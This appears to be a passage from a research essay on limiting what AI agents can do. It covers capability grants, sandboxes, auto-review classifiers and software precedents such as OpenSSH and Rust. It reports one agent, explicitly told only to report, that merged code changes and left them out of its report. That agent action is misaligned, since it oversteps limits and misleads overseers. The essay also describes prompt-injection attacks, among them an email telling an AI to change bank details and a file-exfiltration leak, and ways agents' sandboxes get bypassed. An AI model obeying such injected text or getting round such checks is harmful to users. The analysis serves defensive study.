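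Alhindi tested this prediction with an email that contained a genuine invoice and a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. This fix works because the team needs only the same few details from each email, so a team that had to answer customers' messages would need a different fix.

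A larger test used the banking and chat tasks of AgentDojo, with the model GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when it had only the functions its task required. In runs without attacks, the restricted agent completed 58% of the tasks, compared with 68% when it had every function. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, a real loss is quite possible.

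A misled model doesn't always make every call an attack needs, so Alhindi also tested the worst case, in which a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker wanted. With every function available, the script achieved the attacker's goal in 248 of 249 cases. When the agent had only the functions it needed, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%). This test is a better measure of the boundary because the result doesn't depend on how easily the model is misled.

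These results are better evidence for narrow grants than for seL4. An ordinary tool filter with the same grants would presumably have refused the same calls. The verified kernel would help if an agent attacked the filter itself, which AgentDojo doesn't test. The prototype also ran on an emulated machine in a configuration that seL4's proofs don't cover.

### Capabilities in a language's types

A kernel can identify which program is making a call, but it can't determine what the program's code is doing with a secret. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a programming language to control what the code can do with secrets. Their agent writes short programs in a restricted form of Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs.

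The compiler tracks capabilities through types, which are labels for the kind of value each part of a program handles. If a function can write to a file, its type includes the capability for that file. Secret files come in a wrapper, and the agent's code can process their contents only with functions whose types include no capabilities. Such a function can count the words in a contract, but it can't save the text elsewhere or send it to a server. Its result goes back into the wrapper. The agent can also pass the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model for a summary, which the user can read on screen but the agent can't.

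Types can also make access temporary. A program can request access to a folder for a single block of code. The compiler rejects any code that would keep the capability after the block ends, so nobody has to remember to revoke it.

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of passwords and other secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to extract the secrets, making 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Ten of those 13 leaks came from the user's requests. The test therefore provides more evidence about malicious or deceived users than about prompt injection, which these models mostly resisted even without the wrapper.

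The wrapper applies even to trusted requests, such as the user's own. This is useful when, for instance, a user has pasted in an attacker's prompt. The wrapper protects data only after someone has marked it as secret.

Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without it. But the compiler can't check outside programs that the agent starts, so a coding agent would still need a sandbox to run a project's tests.

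### Objections and replies

The most immediate objection is that existing tools are designed for broad access. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only functions, but an older type of GitHub token gives it about 40 functions, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. In an analysis they cite, 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed.

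A developer can put the broad token inside a tool that hands out narrow references, just as the thread object holds the mailbox. This takes work, but apparently not a huge amount. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of code for the shared part of their system and a few hundred for each new area, such as airline bookings. Moving to seL4 is harder, because most agent software can't run on it directly. Alhindi cites studies in which developers understood capabilities in principle but struggled to use them in code.

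Another objection is that an agent's rights accumulate from task to task. The GitHub user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. An agent that starts with no rights but keeps all those it receives will eventually have broad access again. The obvious remedy is to make grants expire. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a system in which a grant can have a time limit or a maximum number of uses. A sub-agent can receive only rights that its parent has, and a limit set for the task can restrict them further. The system also checks current rights when it restores an agent from a saved state, so that the agent doesn't regain rights the user has since revoked.

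An agent can remember what it read after its right to read it has expired, so Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent's session keep a record of the kinds of access it has had. If the agent has read both untrusted input and private data, the system refuses it any right to send data or change things until someone discards its context. Below that limit, each extra right uses points from the agent's budget, and uses more as the agent gets closer to the forbidden combination. The researchers haven't tested whether agents would plan sensibly with such a budget. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent permissions, name limiting combined rights as one of the main unsolved problems.

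Someone must also decide what to grant. AgentDojo's reference solutions show which functions each task needs, and Alhindi used them to set the grants. A person who had to choose before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks would succeed, so this is a best case. Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't solve the problem. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. If people have to approve each new grant, they may approve broad ones to get on with their work.

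Capabilities can let a user grant access through something they already do. When a user selects an email thread and clicks "help me reply", the mail program can treat that click as permission for the agent to use the thread. This works well when the user can point to what the agent needs, but less well for a vague request like "find out why the build fails", where nobody knows in advance which files and services matter. For such tasks, the owner can set an outer limit on the agent's access, and the agent can ask for more within that limit.

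Finally, an agent can misuse a right it holds. Every attack that succeeded against the narrow grants on AgentDojo used only functions that the user's task required. In about half of these attacks, the agent needed the function for sending money to pay a bill, but used it to pay the attacker instead. A narrower object would stop many of these attacks. For example, the agent could receive an object that can only pay one approved supplier, up to a fixed amount. The information-flow rules from the previous section could also reject an account number that came from an email.

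But the object is reliable only if the information put into it is accurate. If the supplier's invoice is false, an agent with the right to approve invoices can approve it, and the kernel will allow the call.

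## Has focusing review on a small remainder worked in ordinary software?

In the mailbox example, a reviewer had to check three pieces of code to know that the agent couldn't damage the mail. Programmers have built real software on this principle for more than twenty years. The reported results are mostly good, though much of the evidence comes from the people who built the software.

### Capability software

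Around 2002, Combex built a web browser, the DarpaBrowser, in the object-capability language E. A browser's renderer, the part that turns a downloaded page into an image on the screen, has to process whatever a website sends. Combex assumed that an attacker might control the renderer and gave it only the references it needed to display the current page. According to Miller, the US military's research agency DARPA sponsored a security review of the browser and of E itself. The reviewers, David Wagner and Dean Tribble, could skip checking whether the renderer was trustworthy and concentrate on what it could access.

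The reviewers found holes in the boundary. E programs use parts of Java's standard library, and E came with a list of the functions considered safe for them to use. Mettler, Wagner and Close report in *Joe-E* (2010) that, according to the review, a number of functions had been listed by mistake, which gave programs more access than the capability rules allow. In their conclusion, reproduced on the E project's website, ERights, Wagner and Tribble called the experiment a real success and E a promising direction, with many questions still open.

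This was one review of one program, with no review of an ordinary browser for comparison. The reviewers were also close to the project. Tribble had already contributed code to E, and Wagner later helped design Joe-E, which applies the same ideas to Java.

Joe-E is Java without the features that let one part of a program interfere with another. Suppose a program keeps a log, and other parts of the program may add entries but not change or remove them. In Joe-E, a reviewer can confirm this by reading the log's code, which is about ten lines long. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the entire application, because any part could use a feature called reflection to access the log's private data.

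Mettler and colleagues describe two uses of Joe-E. One is a library of over 10,000 lines for reading web pages, which they converted from Java. The other is Waterken, a server that runs web applications that need protection from each other. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. The Java lines, nearly a quarter of the server, can break any of Joe-E's guarantees, so they need as much care as they would in an ordinary program. The Joe-E lines still need review, but the reviewer can take one security property at a time and read only the code that affects it. Mettler and colleagues found this effective when they reviewed Waterken, but they didn't measure how much time it saved or whether it caught more flaws.

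Mettler and colleagues consider the list of permitted library functions a substantial weakness. For example, Java's `getParentFile` returns the folder above a file, so a program with a reference to one file could call it repeatedly to reach the top of the disk. Another Java function opens a named file inside a given folder, but if the program supplies an empty value for the folder, it can open any file. Joe-E blocks the first function and adds a check to the second. Mettler and colleagues checked each function before permitting it, but they acknowledge that they may have permitted one they shouldn't have.

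### OpenSSH without its privileges

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer over a network. Its server needs superuser rights, which give full control of the machine, because it has to start programs on behalf of any user. It also has to process data from strangers who haven't logged in yet. When a single process did both jobs, a bug in the code that handled network data could give a stranger full control of the machine.

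In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split the server in two. A child process handles each connection. Before login, it has no special rights and can see only an empty folder. When it needs something privileged, it asks a second process, the monitor. The monitor accepts a short list of requests at each stage of the login and shuts down if it gets any other. For example, the child can ask for the signature that proves the server's identity, but it never receives the signing key.

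After the split, 17,589 of the 25,980 lines that Provos and colleagues counted (68%) ran without special privileges. They estimated that about two thirds of future programming errors would therefore give an attacker no extra rights, and that only a third of the code needed intensive auditing. They call this a "back of the envelope" analysis because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. About half of the privileged lines belonged to OpenSSL, a cryptography library from another project, so OpenSSH's developers couldn't simply rewrite them.

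A better test is what the split would have done to real flaws. Provos and colleagues discuss five, each of which could have given an attacker superuser rights on the old server:

| Location of the flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker would get after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for a known attack on the protocol | anyone on the network | a process with no special rights |
| zlib, an outside compression library | anyone on the network | a process with no special rights |
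| Challenge-response login | anyone on the network | a process with no special rights |
| Code for channels within a connection | a logged-in user | the rights that user already had |
| Handling of Kerberos login tickets | a logged-in user | the rights that user already had |

The split would have contained the damage from all five flaws, including the one in zlib, which no review of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Some of the flaws became known only after Provos and colleagues had built the new version, so they can't have designed it around those. But five flaws are a small sample, and Provos and colleagues chose which ones to discuss.

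The split required changing only about 2% of the existing lines and adding about 3,000 new ones, and a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH later made the split mandatory.

### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks taking privileges away from code is mostly a distraction. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007), he calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argues that developers should instead reduce the amount of trusted code, meaning code that could violate the user's security requirements if it had a bug. Code with few privileges can still be trusted in this sense.

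His example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't access the disk. But an attacker who took it over could still give the browser false addresses and steal the user's web connections, so its bugs were as urgent to fix as before.

Bernstein contrasts this with code that extracts an email address from a message. In 2003, a bug in the part of the mail server Sendmail that did this let attackers take over the machine. If the system instead limits this code to reading one message and printing one line of text, an attacker who takes complete control of the code can only choose which address it prints. The attacker could already do that by writing the message. The code therefore no longer needs a security review, and the developers can spend that time reviewing code that does.

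Bernstein agrees that concentrating effort on a small remainder works, but he disagrees about how to decide what belongs in it. Under his test, a reviewer compares what an attacker could do after taking over a component with what the user is trying to prevent.

OpenSSH does fairly well on this test. The Netscape helper handled data for every site the user visited, while each OpenSSH child handles one connection. An attacker who takes over a child before login mostly gains control of their own connection. One exception, which Provos and colleagues mention, is that the child could still contact other computers that trust the server's network address.

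qmail itself is weaker evidence for confinement than its reputation suggests. By 2007, Bernstein knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases, none of them a security hole, and nobody had claimed his $500 reward for finding one. Attackers had meanwhile found Sendmail much easier, with fourteen announced holes in 1996 and 1997 alone. qmail also runs its parts under separate accounts with limited rights, but Bernstein concludes that this didn't help. He credits careful programming and a small program, about half the size of Sendmail by his count.

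One of his assumptions later failed. In 2007 he described an unchecked counter, pointed out by the researcher Georgi Guninski, as the closest qmail had come to a security hole. He considered it harmless because available memory limited the counter's growth, and standard configurations limited that memory. In May 2020 the security company Qualys returned to three qmail flaws from 2005 that had gone unfixed because people believed nobody could exploit them in a default installation. Qualys exploited one of them remotely in such an installation (inks, *15 years later*, 2020). *netqmail security update* (Bonaccorso, 2020) announced Debian's fix a few days later.

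Bernstein didn't pay the reward. According to a mailing-list reply from Qualys (2020), he thought the fault lay in the operating system's start-up scripts, not in qmail. This is consistent with his guarantee, which had always excluded problems in the operating system. But the distinction does little to help someone whose mail server has been broken into. If code is safe only under a memory limit, whoever reviews it has to check that something sets the limit.

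### Rust and its unsafe blocks

The largest record comes from the programming language Rust. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory that belongs to something else, and attackers often use such mistakes to take control. Rust's compiler rejects code that could do this. Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler can't check, so programmers put those in blocks marked `unsafe`. A reviewer looking for memory flaws can find these blocks by searching for that word.

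Google has used Rust in its Android operating system for several years, mainly for new code. The number of memory flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, and to fewer than 50 by 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that it dropped below 20% in 2025. Rust isn't the only cause, because Google also writes new Android code in Java and Kotlin, which prevent most of these flaws too, and has added other protections.

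The comparison between languages is more direct. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory flaw, fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Google's C and C++ code. A rate based on one flaw is imprecise, but even a pessimistic estimate of the discovery rate is about 1 per million lines. However, much of the Rust code is new, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws.

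About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the rate of flaws in C or C++, those lines would contain about 200, but Google has found one. Vander Stoep isn't sure why unsafe Rust does so much better, but suggests three reasons. The compiler still makes most of its checks inside an unsafe block, programmers can reason about a small piece of code in isolation, and reviewers look at these blocks more carefully. If the closer review reduced flaws, that would be direct evidence that focusing review on a marked remainder works, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other two.

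The one flaw also shows the value of a second boundary. It was in CrabbyAVIF, an image-reading library, and could have let data run past the end of the memory set aside for it. Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible areas around large blocks of memory, so the program would have crashed instead of letting an attacker in. A crash also helped Google find the flaw, but the crash report didn't make clear what had happened, which slowed the investigation.

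Rust seems to have reduced the work of reviewing as well. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes at Google need about 20% fewer revisions and spend about 25% less time in code review. Google undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but projects weren't assigned to languages at random, so the easier ones may have gone to Rust.

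### How far an unsafe block reaches

A reviewer who read only the 4% would miss some flaws. Suppose a Rust program stores a list in a block of memory and keeps the list's length in a separate number. An unsafe block fetches items from the list after checking that the requested position is less than the length. If a line of ordinary, safe code sets the length too high, the unsafe block will read past the end of the list. The compiler accepts that line because it only changes a number, and the unsafe block itself contains no mistake.

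The reviewer therefore has to read all the code that can change the length. Rust lets a programmer make the length private to one module, a section of the program with its own internal data. The reviewer then only has to read that module. If the length is public, a single unsafe block can mean the reviewer has to read the whole program.

*Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that all the memory flaws it examined involved unsafe code, but many also involved safe code. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (Evans, Campbell and Soffa, 2020) found the `unsafe` keyword in fewer than 30% of Rust libraries, but more than half of the libraries relied on unsafe code somewhere in the libraries they called.

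The remainder to review is therefore larger than the marked lines, but still far smaller than in C, where any line could contain a memory flaw.

### Safe interfaces for web pages

Google has used a similar method against cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone inserts their own code into a web page that other people open. In a typical case, the attacker posts a comment that contains a script. If the website adds the comment to the page unchanged, every reader's browser runs the script. The usual remedy is to convert the special characters in the comment so that the browser displays them as text. Programmers have to do this everywhere outside text enters a page, and in a large application they will sometimes forget.

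Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, described a different approach in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014). The functions that put content into a page now accept only a special type of value, not ordinary text. This type stands for content that is safe to display. Programmers normally get such a value from a template system that converts the special characters automatically. If they try to insert a raw comment, the program doesn't compile.

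Programmers occasionally have a good reason to bypass the template system, for instance to display content that another program has already cleaned. They can do this with a conversion function, but they need approval from security experts to use it. The experts can then review the few uses of that function, while the compiler checks the rest of the application. Google has applied the same idea to database commands by accepting only those whose text comes from the program's own source code.

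Kern reported that cross-site scripting flaws became much rarer in the applications that adopted this approach. Like the Android results, this is a company's account of its own software, with no comparison group. But the design of the approach explains the drop fairly well, because a program containing the most common mistake no longer works.

It also lets experts focus on a narrow question. When they review a conversion, they have to decide whether that particular text can ever contain an attacker's script. If the answer depends on code far away in the application, they can refuse the conversion and ask the programmer to move the check closer to it. People who approve agents' commands seldom have that option.

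### Counting what has gone

All these projects shrink the remainder by changing what code can do. A cruder method is to delete code that nobody uses. Researchers have built tools that do this automatically, and have often measured the improvement by counting gadgets, which are short fragments of a program's existing code. An attacker who finds a bug that lets them redirect the program can chain gadgets together to make it do what they want, without adding any code. Fewer gadgets would seem to make this harder.

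*Is Less Really More?* (Brown and Pande, 2019) showed that the gadget count is misleading. Deleting code sometimes removed a large share of the gadgets but left enough for an attacker to build the same attack. In some cases it introduced new gadgets that were more useful than those removed. New gadgets can appear because the compiler arranges the remaining instructions differently, and because on common processors an attacker can jump into the middle of an instruction, where the same bytes form a different instruction.

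Deleting unused code is still worthwhile because it removes any bugs in that code, and Bernstein's small mail server benefited from having less code to get wrong. But an attacker needs only one working set of gadgets, so Brown and Pande proposed measuring the quality of the gadgets that remain.

The same problem affects any figure for how many of an agent's actions no longer need review. Suppose a company takes away 30 of an agent's 40 GitHub functions. If one of the remaining 10 can publish private files, the company has removed 75% of the functions but may not have reduced the risk of a leak at all. Alhindi's worst-case test on the seL4 kernel is more informative than such a count, because the script tried to achieve each attacker's goal with whatever functions were left.

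### From code to agents

The software that confines an agent is ordinary code, so these results apply to it directly. Developers can write a network proxy in Rust, split it the way Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH, and have experts read the privileged part before any agent uses the proxy. The DarpaBrowser review suggests that the experts should start with the list of what the boundary permits.

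Bernstein's test also works for agents. A sandboxed agent might read email from many customers in a single session. An attacker who takes it over with one message can then distort its replies to all the other customers, as with the Netscape helper, even if the agent can't access the disk. If the company starts a new agent for each customer and gives it access only to that customer's records, the attacker can do little more than distort the replies to their own email.

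Mettler's dissertation, *Language and Framework Support for Reviewably-Secure Software Systems*, defines a system as "reviewably secure" if an experienced programmer with its source code can easily verify its security. But nobody can read an agent's actions in advance the way a programmer can read every instruction in an unsafe block before it runs, because the agent chooses each action only after seeing the result of the last.

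This changes how much review the remainder needs. Google's engineers can review an unsafe block once, and the result holds on every phone that runs it until someone changes the block or something it depends on. But the company in the earlier example has 700 actions to review today and another 700 tomorrow. Reviewers who approve today's push learn very little about tomorrow's, because the agent will have written different code.

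Judging whether an agent's action is allowed is also harder than judging whether Rust code has a memory flaw. Rust's compiler and reviewers work with an exact definition of such a flaw, but whether an agent may delete a folder often depends on what its user meant, which no compiler can check.

Some of an agent's work can be turned back into code that people read in advance. Odersky and colleagues do this for individual tasks with their compiler-checked Scala programs, and a company can do it for recurring approvals. If reviewers approve the same kind of database update fifty times a week, an engineer can write a narrow tool for it, and a security expert can review the tool once. The agent can then use the tool without asking, as long as it checks everything the reviewers had been checking by hand.

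## How much of an agent's work stays inside the boundary?

In programming, a sandbox can keep more than nine actions in ten away from reviewers. The clearest figures come from Trębacz and colleagues, who broke down 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 had to leave it, and a reviewing model approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to carry on after 4 of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other 3.

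Trębacz and colleagues call this breakdown illustrative, but it fits two rates they measured. The model approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, and 99.93% of all actions went ahead. If both rates describe the same work, the denied actions were 0.9% of the requests and 0.07% of all actions, so about 8% of all actions were requests to leave the sandbox.

OpenAI claims that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewing model than in manual mode (3 stops instead of 720). The sandbox is the same in both modes, so the whole difference comes from having a model answer in the person's place. The sandbox itself reduces the number of actions that need review from 10,000 to 720, a factor of about 14. Even that overstates its benefit, since few people would want to approve every file an agent reads. The 720 actions still need review, and a company that reads only the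 last 3 relies on the model's judgment for the other 717.

Many of the 720 were probably harmless, since Trębacz and colleagues say the actions that need approval are often mundane network calls or simple Python scripts. They warn that the ratios depend on the use, the environment and the sandbox settings. A company whose agents mostly deploy software would presumably send a larger share to review.

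### Actions, prompts and chats

Other companies have published figures that look similar but measure different things. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its agents stop 40% less often in a sandbox.

| Product | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Codex inside OpenAI | actions | 7.2% leave the sandbox, 0.03% stop for a person |
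| Claude Code | permission prompts | 84% fewer with the sandbox |
| Cursor | stops | 40% fewer with the sandbox |
| Cursor with a reviewing model | chats | about 7% have at least one interruption |
| Claude Code's auto mode at Gusto, a payroll company | sessions | about 10% have at least one blocked action |

An 84% cut in prompts doesn't mean 84% of actions stay in the sandbox, because many actions caused no prompt even before the sandbox was added. In the ten-action task, the boundary cut prompts from seven to two, or by 71%, while 80% of the actions ran without review. One prompt can also cover many actions if the user answers "don't ask again".

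Figures given per chat or per session depend on how many actions each one contains. If a chat has 50 actions, each with the same independent chance of interrupting the user, and 7% of chats are interrupted, then about 0.15% of actions cause an interruption. With 10 actions per chat, the figure is about 0.7%. Cursor compares its 7% of chats with the roughly 40% of actions that some business customers had previously seen blocked. Since one figure counts chats and the other counts actions, the comparison doesn't show how much the new system improved things.

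The number of interruptions per task probably matters most to users. At OpenAI's rates, about 7 actions in a 100-action task would go to the reviewing model, and about one such task in 33 would stop for a person. The information-flow experiments measured approvals per task directly, but they used benchmarks and simulated approvers.

### Three tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode lets some actions through before its classifier looks at anything. Anthropic describes three tiers:

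| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reading and searching files, navigating code, updating a to-do list, and anything the user's own narrow rules allow | they run, because the tools can't change anything or the user has allowed them |
| 2 | creating and editing files inside the project | they run, because people can review the edits through version control |
| 3 | shell commands, web requests, outside tools, starting other agents, and file changes outside the project | the classifier decides |

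In the ten-action task, with the sandbox off and no user-defined rules, the agent can read and search the project freely, and it can edit the function because the edit is reversible. The classifier has to judge the other six actions, which are the three test runs, the download, the local record and the push. When the agent worked inside the boundary, only the download and the push needed review.

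The difference comes from shell commands, which the classifier has to judge because no sandbox limits their effects. Auto mode therefore removes many user prompts but does much less to reduce the number of actions that still need review.

According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the allowlist run immediately, commands that can work in the sandbox run there, and a classifier model handles the rest. The classifier therefore reviews only actions that can't run in the sandbox, which excludes ordinary test runs.

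### Irreversible and dangerous

Auto mode's second tier relies on undoing mistakes, and most of what agents do can apparently be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who run agents on the company's models. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls sampled, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

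Anthropic's model Claude made these judgments from each call and its context, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. It could also answer that the context didn't give enough information to decide. Separately, it scored the risk of each call from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). Anthropic set no strict criteria for the levels in between, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring how risky any one of them is.

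The researchers couldn't read the customers' calls for privacy reasons, so they checked the results against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes wrongly found one, so the 73% is probably too high. Claude also couldn't distinguish real work from tests. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades in the sample took place.

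The 0.8% figure is also sensitive to labelling errors because the category is so rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8% would be mistakes. Anthropic doesn't give an error rate for this label in its main text.

Even a perfect count of irreversible actions would include some low-risk actions and miss some dangerous ones. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but the group of calls that sent such reminders had an average risk score of only 1.7. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Showing a record to the wrong person does harm, but retrieving it changes nothing in the database, so a company that reviewed only permanent changes would miss these calls.

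An action can also do harm before anyone reverses it. If an agent makes a private folder public, strangers may copy the files before the owner changes the setting back. Anthropic's researchers also judged each call separately, so they couldn't detect harm that several calls cause together.

A small share of actions can still affect a large share of tasks. If each call in a 100-call task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such tasks would contain at least one irreversible call. The true share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work.

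### Work that has to leave the boundary

Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample. It suits a sandbox unusually well because an agent can make a hundred edits and run the tests after each one before anything reaches other people, so the team can review a single push.

Now suppose a shop has an agent that handles refund requests. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's rules, pays the refund and emails the customer. Read-only tools are enough for the first three steps. The payment and the email have to take effect outside the sandbox, so blocking them would stop the agent from doing its job. A hundred requests therefore involve 500 actions, and a sandbox can't make 200 of them (40%) harmless.

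Narrower tools help to some extent. The shop could give the agent a payment tool that can refund only the price of an order, up to $50, to the card used to pay for it. Someone would then review only the larger refunds. The tool stops an attacker from diverting the money, but the agent can still refund customers who aren't entitled to it. The shop would have to accept those losses or review the small refunds too.

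The same is true of most work that consists of sending, buying, deploying or changing shared records. An agent can prepare a deployment in a test environment, but the new version eventually has to go live, so the number of risky actions grows with the number of finished tasks, however well the company isolates the preparation. Office agents often do this kind of work. Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork's virtual machine confines any damage to the folder the user has chosen, but only until the user adds connectors, which link the agent to outside services.

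There is less evidence from outside programming, but it suggests that this kind of work is growing. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of public servers (packages of tools) that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

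Most of the tools that change things support medium-stakes work, according to Stein's measure, which is based on a survey of how much decisions in each occupation affect other people. Finance is an exception, with many more tools than the overall pattern predicts. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools usually do the less risky parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

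Stein counted downloads rather than actions, and treated each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, even though a developer may install a tool and never use it. Software tools made up about 90% of server downloads, so the rise in tools that change things partly reflects coding agents. However, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. These are the hardest to restrict, because the same browser can fetch a document, place an order or download malware.

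Some agents now shop and log in for their users. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud. Between July and September 2026, more than 65% of Arkose's customers encountered AI agents at logins, registrations or checkouts. This is a share of businesses, so it doesn't show how many purchases agents made, and Arkose has a commercial interest in the trend. No company seems to have published a breakdown like OpenAI's for agents that do office work or make purchases.

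The actions that need review don't always get it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action. The 70% may include agents that do nothing risky. *Who Approved This?* (2026) gives a more detailed account of a financial technology start-up where coding agents used the accounts of human staff. Someone other than the author of a change was supposed to approve the final version before it entered the shared code. While the company was setting up this process, only 103 of 391 changes (26.3%) met its requirements. Most of the others had no such approval.

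The start-up relied heavily on instructions. In August, an agent that had been explicitly told to report and take no action merged two changes into the shared code. Its report didn't mention the merges, and staff discovered them through a routine query. Over 18 days in September and October, staff wrote 45 standing rules for later agents to read. Technical measures fully enforced 3 of the rules and partly enforced 7. The other 35 were only instructions, so they didn't shrink the remaining set.

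### The cost of a tight boundary

A boundary can remove the need for review by preventing the agent from doing the work. In the FLOWSH experiments, the strict sandbox did this on nearly every command-line task. Looser boundaries take effort to set up and maintain. Anthropic calls its sandbox "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability, and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. *Agentics*, a programmer's blog post, describes the choice as either taking a month to build an isolated service for the agent or spending the whole day pressing enter on permission prompts.

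Many people switch the protection off. In the forum thread *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a user reports that GitHub's command-line tool worked once when they asked the agent to run it, then failed until they told the agent to turn off the sandbox.

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. In addition, nearly half of active command-line users had rules in June 2026 that allowed practically every command. According to Anthropic, the share of users with rules for shell commands was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

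Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI. Some users switch to Full Access mode, which has no sandbox. A sizable minority inside the company let Codex run any command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its protections off. Cursor's users also wrote rules that were too broad, and some allowed `find`, which searches for files but can also delete them or run a program on each one. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose to build a sandbox rather than more detailed allowlists.

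Users can import a workaround without noticing. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examines skills, which are reusable files of instructions for agents. If a checkpoint exists only as an instruction, a skill can cancel it with another instruction. A skill can also lead an agent to bypass a check that software enforces, for instance with an instruction to add `--force` to a command.

People require approval less often as they gain experience with an agent. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. Interrupting works well when an agent is editing the wrong file, but it is too late once the agent has sent an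 email.

A low number of prompts is hard to interpret, because a session with every check switched off has no prompts, just like a session inside a perfect boundary. A company that wants to know how well its boundary works has to count the actions that ran without review and find out what stopped each kind from doing harm.

When too many harmless actions need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them. Users can ask Codex to analyse past session records and find requests that keep recurring. They can then let Codex write to a specific scratch folder, or add a rule for an exact command such as `cargo test` or `pnpm run lint`, while avoiding rules that cover every command starting with `python` or `curl`.

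The scratch folder is a small, well-defined extension. The recommended rules are riskier than they look, because they let the commands run outside the sandbox. `cargo test` runs the project's tests, which the agent is allowed to edit, and `pnpm run lint` runs whatever script the project defines as `lint`. Under either rule, an agent could write a harmful program inside the project and run it with access to the whole computer. Fewer actions would need review, but the agent could do more damage.

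## How can permitted actions still do harm?

A rule like the one for `cargo test` leaves an unintended gap in the boundary. Agents can also do harm through actions that the boundary permits on purpose, or by breaking through a part of it that everyone thought was secure. A tighter boundary prevents some of these harms. Others are found only when someone reviews the finished work or samples the agent's actions inside the boundary.

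### What an allowlist entry grants

Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account even though its virtual machine stayed secure and its network check worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of hosts that the agent could safely contact. After the leak, its engineers concluded that each entry is better understood as granting the agent every function it can reach through that host. The entry for Anthropic's own service therefore also allowed file uploads to any customer's account, including the attacker's.

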